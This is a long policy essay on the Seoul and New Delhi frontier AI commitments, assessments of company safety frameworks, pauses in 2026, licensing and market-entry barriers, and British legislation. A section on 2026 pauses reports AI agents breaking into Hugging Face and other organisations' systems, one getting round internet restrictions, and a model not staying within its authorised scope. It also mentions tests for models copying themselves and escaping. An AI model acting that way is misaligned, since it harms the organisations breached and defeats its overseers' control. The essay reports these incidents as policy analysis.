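India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Of these nine, only the five international companies had signed at Seoul.

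In the first promise, companies agreed to produce anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI that could inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. This information would be valuable to governments, which otherwise have to rely on surveys or guess. Anthropic, one of the signatories, had already been publishing such findings in its Economic Index since early 2025. Because the companies hold the underlying data, what officials learn will depend on which questions the companies choose to answer. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described the selective release of information as one way industry influences policy, so the promise could either reduce that influence or give companies another way to exert it.

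The second promise is to strengthen tests of how well models work across languages and cultures, especially in the global South. Its stated aim is to make models more useful and reliable for people developers have neglected. It may also help with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the promise the first requirement of its kind, clear though not binding, and credited years of research and advocacy for it. If they are right, people outside the largest companies helped put it on the agenda.

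The companies kept their discretion here too. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reported that participants could choose their own evaluation tools and methods. A company might therefore test its model in ten Indian languages with hard questions, or in two with easy ones, and report progress either way. Vaishnaw described the text much as Lee had described the Seoul commitments, saying in Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) that the companies had "come together to make a set of voluntary commitments". He didn't say in that statement who had drafted them either.

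Neither New Delhi promise covers risk thresholds, safeguards against severe misuse, the security of model weights or the circumstances in which a company would stop. The five companies that had signed at Seoul did not withdraw their earlier promises by signing new ones. But the Indian developers joined a text with no comparable limits, so the New Delhi commitments added more companies without extending the most demanding promises to them.

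Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long called for binding rules on AI, told Nolan that it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. He hoped they would be a first step toward binding international agreements in which governments keep their peoples safe. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, was more critical. He said that delegates talking in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

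## Have companies kept the Seoul commitments, and what happens when they do not?

Twelve of the 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and eight have not published one that covers severe risks. Outside assessors give even the best frameworks middling grades, and four leading companies have weakened their promises to stop. Companies that fell short have faced bad publicity and, in one case, a letter from British parliamentarians, but the commitments include no penalties.

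### Who published a framework?

The promise to publish is the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Shortly after that date, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of signatories and their frameworks, had 11 entries, including one from xAI that was only a draft. Nvidia followed, and in March METR (2025) counted its framework as the twelfth. No other signatory had joined the list by December 2025.

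| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by the deadline or soon after | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft at the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

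Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Being behind the frontier might excuse such a company from applying thresholds, but it is a weak excuse for missing a deadline the company had accepted. MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the deadline only three days before it fell.

### What the frameworks contain

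A company could publish a framework and still leave out much of what it promised at Seoul. In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each of the 12 frameworks. All 12 include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set them for halting development.

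Only six of the frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment, as the Seoul text requires: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework has neither condition and no capability thresholds. It focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. METR recorded whether a framework included an element, not how firm it was, so these counts favor the companies.

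The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on their frameworks nine days after the Paris deadline. It found that ten had failed to carry out at least one part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group criticised all the companies' risk thresholds as vague and incomplete.

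Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, applied a much harsher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two more reviewed them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

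A framework that combined the best practice from each of the 12 companies would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was a central part of what they had promised at Seoul. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and many of their criteria go beyond the Seoul text, so Anthropic's score does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. They also scored firm wording above vague wording, which helped Meta finish slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, although other assessors rank Google DeepMind above Meta. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

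The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice, using evidence up to June 2026. The experts gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its reviewers include prominent advocates of regulation such as Stuart Russell, so a more sympathetic panel might have graded higher.

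| Assessor | What it graded | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | The 16 original signatories, against the Seoul promise | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks, against 65 risk-management criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies' approach to safety frameworks | Anthropic, B- | DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

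The institute gave Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral, a signatory, and DeepSeek, a non-signatory, both got an F. None of the four has published a framework. Four companies are too few to prove much, but signing without publishing a framework seems to have made almost no difference.

### How companies treated their White House promises

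All these assessors worked mainly from the frameworks, but a company can write a good policy and ignore it. The closest study of what companies did after making a promise is about the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments.

The researchers broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

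The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored 13%. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about securing weights made little sense for them. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did either, because the company may have been doing the same things before.

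Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them or to inform the public. The Seoul text improved on this by requiring each company to publish a framework by a fixed date, but it did not appoint anyone to monitor compliance either.

### Late reports on Gemini and Grok

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

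Both sides had a point. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. The text includes a general promise of transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The complaint was stronger under the White House commitments, which Google had also accepted, because companies had promised in them to publish a report on each significant new model when it came out.

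The case against xAI is harder to answer. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The February draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds and released a model card for Grok 4.

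xAI could fairly say that a draft binds nobody. But it had signed a text under which a company sets its thresholds in advance, and it removed them after a model had passed them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly justifying the change. Unless a company publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something about the risk or merely found the old rule inconvenient.

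### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic did give reasons for weakening its pause commitment when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. In the new version it promised only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors' position. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

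Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This argument is serious, and Nate Soares had raised a similar problem in 2023, but it was just as strong in May 2024, when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments. The promise to stop in those commitments has no exception for a company with reckless rivals. A joint promise can also reduce the problem, since each company has some assurance that the others will stop too.

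Anthropic could appeal to the clause that lets a company's approach "evolve" if it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. But the clause refers to developments in the science, and Anthropic's main reason was competition. The clause also covers how a company meets the commitments, not whether it must meet them. Anthropic can therefore change its tests, thresholds or safeguards and stay within the text, but replacing a promise to stop with a promise to consider stopping is much harder to reconcile with it.

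Version 3.0 falls short of the firm stopping rule that companies had agreed to set out, but Anthropic would break the promise in practice only if it concluded that a model's risks were intolerable and carried on anyway. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy since February 2026, so critics need to check the latest one to know what Anthropic currently promises.

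Before Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors, Google DeepMind had warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had since effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and that Meta had also backslid. In METR's comparison, Anthropic and these three companies were among the six whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, were not in the institute's index.

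The reviewers see this as a race to the bottom, because if every company may relax its rules when a competitor does, one weak framework can loosen all the others. Anthropic would presumably reply that the race exists with or without its promise. Both points can be true, and together they support a rule that applies to everyone more strongly than they support either version of Anthropic's policy.

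### Why did companies pause in 2026?

Some companies paused work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

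In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Public incidents are the most obvious cause, since most of these decisions came soon after one. OpenAI's own framework also seems to have mattered. In August the company said it could not rule out that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls. The framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted.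 This is consistent with the Seoul text, under which the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

Government pressure is harder to assess. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly already investigating the leading laboratories when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that does not show why a company paused. The clearest official intervention had come in June. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The government overrode Anthropic's decision to release the model with safeguards, which nobody has the power to do under the Seoul commitments.

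The reported reasons for the pauses were incidents, test results and OpenAI's own threshold, not a promise made in Seoul two years earlier. The decisions were also narrower than that promise, since most were temporary and several covered only part of a company's work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a decision not to deploy, though a company may release a shelved product later.

By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of a wider pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, though the promises they made at Seoul did not depend on others stopping.

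### What follows a breach?

No company appears to have lost its place among the signatories. The UK government's page for the commitments lists companies added in February 2025 and, as of June 2026, shows no removals. Mistral and Z.ai therefore have the same official recognition as companies that wrote a framework. The parliamentarians' letter publicly rebuked Google, but they could not compel it to answer.

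Under the definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), outsiders must be able to see what a company does, some body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rated AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing all three conditions. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers considered a weakening, no external body could object or penalise it. The ratings are one analyst's judgement. He is right about the lack of penalties, but his claim that information depends entirely on the companies is a little too strong, since outside testers see some models before release.

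Defenders of voluntary promises, such as Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, hoped the promises would give critics a standard to hold companies to, and this has partly happened. METR and SaferAI could compare 12 frameworks because companies had published them, mostly after Seoul. Critics could accuse xAI of withholding test results because it had promised to share them. They could also see that Anthropic had retreated from an earlier promise because that promise was in writing.

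The standard works best for simple facts, such as whether a framework exists or a model card came out on time. It works badly for the judgements that matter most, such as whether a model's remaining risk is below the threshold. An outsider who doubts that it is usually lacks the test results to show otherwise, and the threshold may be too vague to settle the argument. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' own risk management than as a means of outside accountability. They also note that Californian law now provides for fines when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

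Publicity also puts the most pressure on the companies that disclose most. Reviewers could criticise Anthropic's change of policy in detail because they had both versions, while Mistral published nothing, which left them little else to discuss. A company that cares only about avoiding embarrassment might reasonably conclude that it is safer to sign and stay quiet. The British and South Korean governments could change that incentive without any new law by publishing a yearly list of signatories that have no framework, or by taking their names off the page.

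## Did the summits create licences or other barriers to new firms?

None of the texts from the four summits requires a licence or sets any other legal condition for entering the AI market. Licensing was under discussion at the time, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked the US Senate for it less than six months before Bletchley. It is more plausible that the summits created barriers indirectly. Some of the promises companies made at Seoul are easier to keep for a company with closed models, and legislators could later turn voluntary practices into legal duties that small firms struggle to afford.

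### OpenAI's proposal for a licensing agency

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator asked the witnesses which rules they would make. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he also wanted models to have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts to audit the results. He thought a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to apply, but preferred one based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

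Altman proposed a US or global agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). His written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), also asked policymakers to consider how to implement licensing "on a global scale". An international summit on AI safety was an obvious place to pursue this.

Two months later, in their paper on frontier regulation, Anderljung and colleagues, including OpenAI staff, described how licences might work. A company could need a licence to deploy a model widely, much as a drug needs approval before it goes on sale. They also considered a licence to develop a model, because somebody could steal a dangerous one before its release. To get this licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks before training began.

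They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk work, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators have enough expertise. Their remedies included subsidies for smaller organisations and waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry.

### Why critics suspected the leading companies

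The critics had good reasons to be suspicious. The leading companies sold access to closed models, and open models threatened that business. These companies also had expertise that officials lacked, and one of them had publicly asked for licences. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups, according to Fortune (2023).

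In the same article, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that releasing powerful models openly would prove unwise because people could use them to do great harm. But he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping them closed. His remarks show that OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety reason, and that the commercial one mattered more at the time, but they don't show that the company invented the danger.

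Some of Altman's testimony also supported the critics. When Senator Cory Booker raised the concentration of corporate power at the hearing, Altman replied that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in this, but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to watch. A licensing agency might therefore have little reason to want more of them.

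The dispute became more heated just before Bletchley. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). In the same interview, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), he objected to "burdensome licensing requirements".

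In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, so he too was defending his employer's strategy.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is fair evidence against the suggestion that fear of extinction is a corporate invention, but it doesn't rule out LeCun's further point that sincere scientists may inadvertently help companies that want to close the market.

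Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in the week of the summit, warned that governments could concentrate power by rushing into the wrong kind of regulation. Its signatories, eventually more than 1,800, conceded that open models carry risks but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also wanted lower barriers for new companies. Ng, LeCun, two of Mistral's leaders and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz signed, all of whom had a stake in the outcome or worked for firms that did. Amba Kak and Marietje Schaake, who had criticised big companies' influence over the summit from outside the industry, also signed. Another signatory, Anne Bouverot, later organised the Paris summit as President Macron's envoy, so opponents of entry barriers also had a role in the summits.

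At the Paris summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent, as quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. This is a good question, but it also applies to companies that ask not to be regulated. In the same speech, Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, many of which were incumbents themselves (Euronews, 2025).

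The leading companies disagreed about regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier position, and he warned against a "silly mistake" that would hold back American innovation. He softened his position just as more rivals were appearing, which would be surprising if he had wanted licences mainly to exclude them.

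### How a licence protects an incumbent

A licence can favour large companies even if the regulator treats every applicant alike. Much of the work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, costs roughly the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Approval also takes time, and an established company can sell its existing models while it waits.

Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost any applicant $20 million, and the regulator takes nine months to decide. All the figures below are hypothetical.

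| Hypothetical example | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $10 billion in yearly revenue | $200 million from investors |
| Cost of the application | $20 million | $20 million |
| Application as a share of money available | 0.2% | 10% |
| Running costs during the review | Paid from sales of existing models | $90 million, at $10 million a month |
| Total cost to the newcomer before approval | Not applicable | $110 million, or 55% of its money |

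Waiting for a licence hurts a new firm more than applying for one does. Its model may no longer be competitive by the time the firm gets the licence, and investors who foresee this may not fund the company.

The result depends on where the threshold lies. If only models that cost $1 billion to train needed a licence, the same $20 million would add 2% to the training bill, and most start-ups would never have to apply. But a nine-month delay would still cost about $75 million for a company with $1 billion sitting idle and investors who expect 10% a year. Altman's promise to spare small firms would therefore protect firms that stay small, but a firm about to catch up with OpenAI would bear the full cost.

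Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside Altman, also supported licensing. But he warned that regulation might do little for safety and "just keep out the little players", because only big companies could bear the burden.

### Checking the texts for six barriers

The table covers the main texts from the four summits, together with Emerging Processes. "No" means that the text does not impose the barrier.

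| Text | Licence | Registration | Compute cap | Compulsory audit | New liability | Limit on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Processes | No | No; suggests notice before training | No | No; recommends audits | No | No; leaves the choice to developers |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley statement on testing | No | No | No | No; supports outside tests | No | No |
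| Seoul Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | No | No | No | No; outside tests "as appropriate" | No | Only if the company finds the risk intolerable |
| Paris statement | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi commitments | No | No | No | No | No | No |

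The closest thing to registration is the British suggestion that companies tell the government about a large training run before it starts, but a company that doesn't can still train and sell the model. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model in the extreme case is stronger, but it binds only the companies that chose to make it, and each of them decides when it applies. A new firm can enter the market without signing anything.

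Some of the texts favour easier entry. The Paris statement includes "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities, and the ministers at Seoul wanted small firms to have better access to AI resources. Neither text obliges governments to act on these aims, so these passages have about as little effect on new firms as the safety passages do.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that companies used the summits to obtain licences. A leading company had publicly asked governments for licensing, and a detailed paper had explained how to carry it out, but the summit texts did not include the idea. Companies might still have hoped to get licences from national legislatures.

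### Softer barriers

The Seoul commitments could hinder developers of open models, though less directly than critics feared. In AGORA's copy, both promises to secure model weights refer to "unreleased" weights, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose breaks neither. Meta and Mistral, which both released models openly, signed the commitments.

The difficulty comes when a model reaches a company's risk threshold. Suppose two companies have trained equally capable models that could help someone make a pathogen. The first company offers its model only through its own service, so it can filter answers, watch for suspicious requests and ban users. It may reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second wants to let people download its model's weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but a user with a copy can retrain it to answer them, and the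 company can't recall the copy. Under the same promise and threshold, the first company could release its model and the second might have to withhold the weights.

This is a disadvantage for open developers, but it comes from the difference in risk as well as from the text. It affects Meta as much as a start-up, so it divides companies by how they release models more than by size. The UK government took a similar view in Emerging Processes, which lists the choice between offering a model through a controlled service and open-sourcing it as one that needs careful thought.

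Expensive tests could become a barrier to new firms if customers or investors expected them. A bank might refuse to buy a model whose developer had no safety framework, or an insurer might demand outside evaluations. The Seoul text would then have created a standard that buyers and insurers would enforce even though no law required it.

The cost of this is hard to estimate. The Seoul text gives no figure, and signatories need only provide "sufficient resources", which a small company could interpret modestly. The start-up Magic published a framework, so a small company can evidently afford to write one. It may not be able to afford specialists to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but signatories can decide how much testing is appropriate. Mistral has stayed in business without a framework, which suggests that customers do not yet insist on one.

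Later laws could more plausibly create barriers, because they can make a voluntary practice compulsory. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (August 2024), Mozilla warned that the Californian safety bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and harm open source. Legislators had introduced the bill in February, three months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have been its original model. The law California eventually passed exempts smaller developers from its strictest rules, which removes much of the cost for newcomers.

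### Who entered the market after Bletchley?

New companies kept reaching or approaching the frontier. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, announced its first chatbot within days of the Bletchley summit. It had already accepted the Seoul commitments when its Grok 3 model passed 10²⁶ training operations in February 2025, so the commitments evidently did not stop it from catching up on computing power.

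DeepSeek, a Chinese developer also founded in 2023, is a better test because it did not sign. In January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, on some of the hardest mathematics and programming tests of the day. OpenAI had first previewed o1 only four months earlier. No summit text had prevented DeepSeek from developing or releasing R1.

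The list of signatories doesn't suggest that new firms were excluded either, since newcomers joined both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments. Signing brought these companies some recognition, but they did not have to sign in order to sell a model.

None of this proves that the summits had no effect on entry. xAI was backed by one of the world's richest men and DeepSeek by a hedge fund, so both could bear costs that would stop an ordinary start-up. A list of successful entrants also leaves out the firms that would matter most to the claim, those that never started or that decided to adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. There may also have been more entrants, or more open releases, without the summits.

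The gap between open and closed models isn't a reliable measure of regulation either. It can widen because chips are expensive or companies stop sharing their methods, and narrow because someone finds a cheaper way to train. DeepSeek also had to work around American export controls on advanced chips, which were separate from the summits and a far more concrete barrier than anything in the declarations. Better evidence of a hidden effect would be a contract that required a Seoul-style framework, or an investor who turned down a start-up for lacking one.

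### When is a barrier justified?

Even if the summits had led to licences that harmed small firms, those licences could have been justified. Governments already require permission to sell medicines, run banks and fly passengers, as Anderljung and colleagues note. These rules favour companies that can afford to comply, but few people would let a small laboratory sell untested drugs to make the market more competitive. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous if a start-up built it. Altman said that smaller companies would also have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can do great harm.

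Opponents reply that governments should punish misuse rather than regulate the tool itself. Platformer illustrated their view with a newly invented hammer. A government could require every buyer to get a licence, or it could let anyone buy a hammer and prosecute people who hit others with it. Prosecution is clearly the better policy for hammers, but it works less well for a tool that could help one person kill thousands, because it would come too late for the victims.

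A rule that profits a company therefore deserves close examination, but the profit alone is not a reason to reject it. The rule should address a danger serious enough to justify the lost competition, and there should be no equally effective measure that burdens companies less. For instance, a public institute could test small companies' models for free, which would remove much of the $20 million in the example above. A legal deadline for the regulator's decision would help even more, because most of the newcomer's losses came from waiting.

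These choices have become more pressing since the summits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all come to support regulation. It noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

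## Did the summit texts delay binding law or supply its content?

The summits probably supplied some of the content of later laws, though mostly indirectly, and the evidence that they delayed any law is weak. The European Union and three American states now legally require the largest developers to do part of what companies promised at Seoul. Britain hosted the first summit and later promised a law, but in December 2026 it still had none for frontier developers. Its ministers cite voluntary arrangements as a reason to wait, but they seem to have shelved their bill because of American politics rather than a summit text.

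### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the delay hypothesis, voluntary texts reduce the pressure for a law because ministers can tell voters that they have acted. If so, we should see officials citing company promises when asked why there is no law, bills stalling or shrinking soon after a summit, and companies offering new promises when legislation looks close.

Under the supply hypothesis, legislators take the duties in a voluntary text and make them compulsory. If so, laws should repeat those duties, ideally including some that legislators could not have found elsewhere, and the people who wrote the laws should acknowledge the text as a source.

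The summit texts could have both delayed binding law and supplied its content, since a government may rely on promises for two years and then copy them into a statute. Nobody can prove either hypothesis, because we can't observe what would have happened without the 2024 Seoul summit. But the order of events rules out some versions of each.

### Britain's missing law

The British government did not present Bletchley as a replacement for law. A week after the summit, the technology department told MPs in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it wanted international agreements to rest on "a robust domestic regulatory framework for AI", and promised to explain its next steps by the end of the year. When the explanation came, in February 2024, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation but proposed none yet. Sunak had held much the same view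 before the summit, so Bletchley does not seem to have delayed legislation.

Labour won the election of July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The speech came less than two months after the Seoul commitments, so if they had relieved the pressure for a law, the effect was brief.

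Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that November that the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, the bill was narrow and would have required companies with models like the one behind ChatGPT to submit them for testing to Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute. This would have turned the main idea of the Bletchley testing plan into a legal duty. If the bill had passed, Britain would have been the clearest case of a summit text supplying the content of a law.

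The UK government's AI bill never appeared. Computer Weekly reported in March 2026 that a draft had been due at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, and that neither had been published. Mediafax reported in June 2025 that the government had postponed the bill to align itself with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment in AI. By then, Kyle wanted a broader law that would also cover copyright, which the government was disputing with the House of Lords and musicians such as Elton John.

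Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected the same cause, which the law firm Lewis Silkin calls the "Washington effect", meaning that other governments become less willing to adopt new rules when the United States signals caution. This is a lawyer's guess, not inside information. The first deadline also passed before Trump took office, though after he won the election. Still, the Washington effect explains the postponement better than the Seoul commitments do, since those were already in place when Labour made its promise.

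The public still wanted rules. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which Mediafax cited, 88% of Britons wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

The voluntary arrangements made it easier for the government to keep waiting. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain could legislate if its agreements with developers no longer gave enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*. He pointed out that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. As the delay hypothesis predicts, he treated a voluntary scheme as the default and law as the fallback. That scheme was the access for government testers that companies had agreed to at Bletchley,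 not the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul.

That access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. The Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models. Narayan announced in a speech on 12 October that the institute's tests had resumed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute might not have overridden an American order either, but a government that relies on goodwill needs it from both the companies and Washington.

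In the same speech, Narayan told the companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He was still asking for roughly what sixteen companies had promised at Seoul more than two years earlier.

### What the cyber bill would change

Narayan also promised to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled its amendment on 19 October and plans to follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation.

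Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. She thought a model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill if an energy company used the model.

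Miller, in *Cyber security*, described the AI clause much more modestly. It lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, while near misses are reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's firm monitors AI agents and Smith dislikes the regulation, so neither is neutral. But much will depend on secondary legislation, and a broad power that ministers never use would change nothing for developers.

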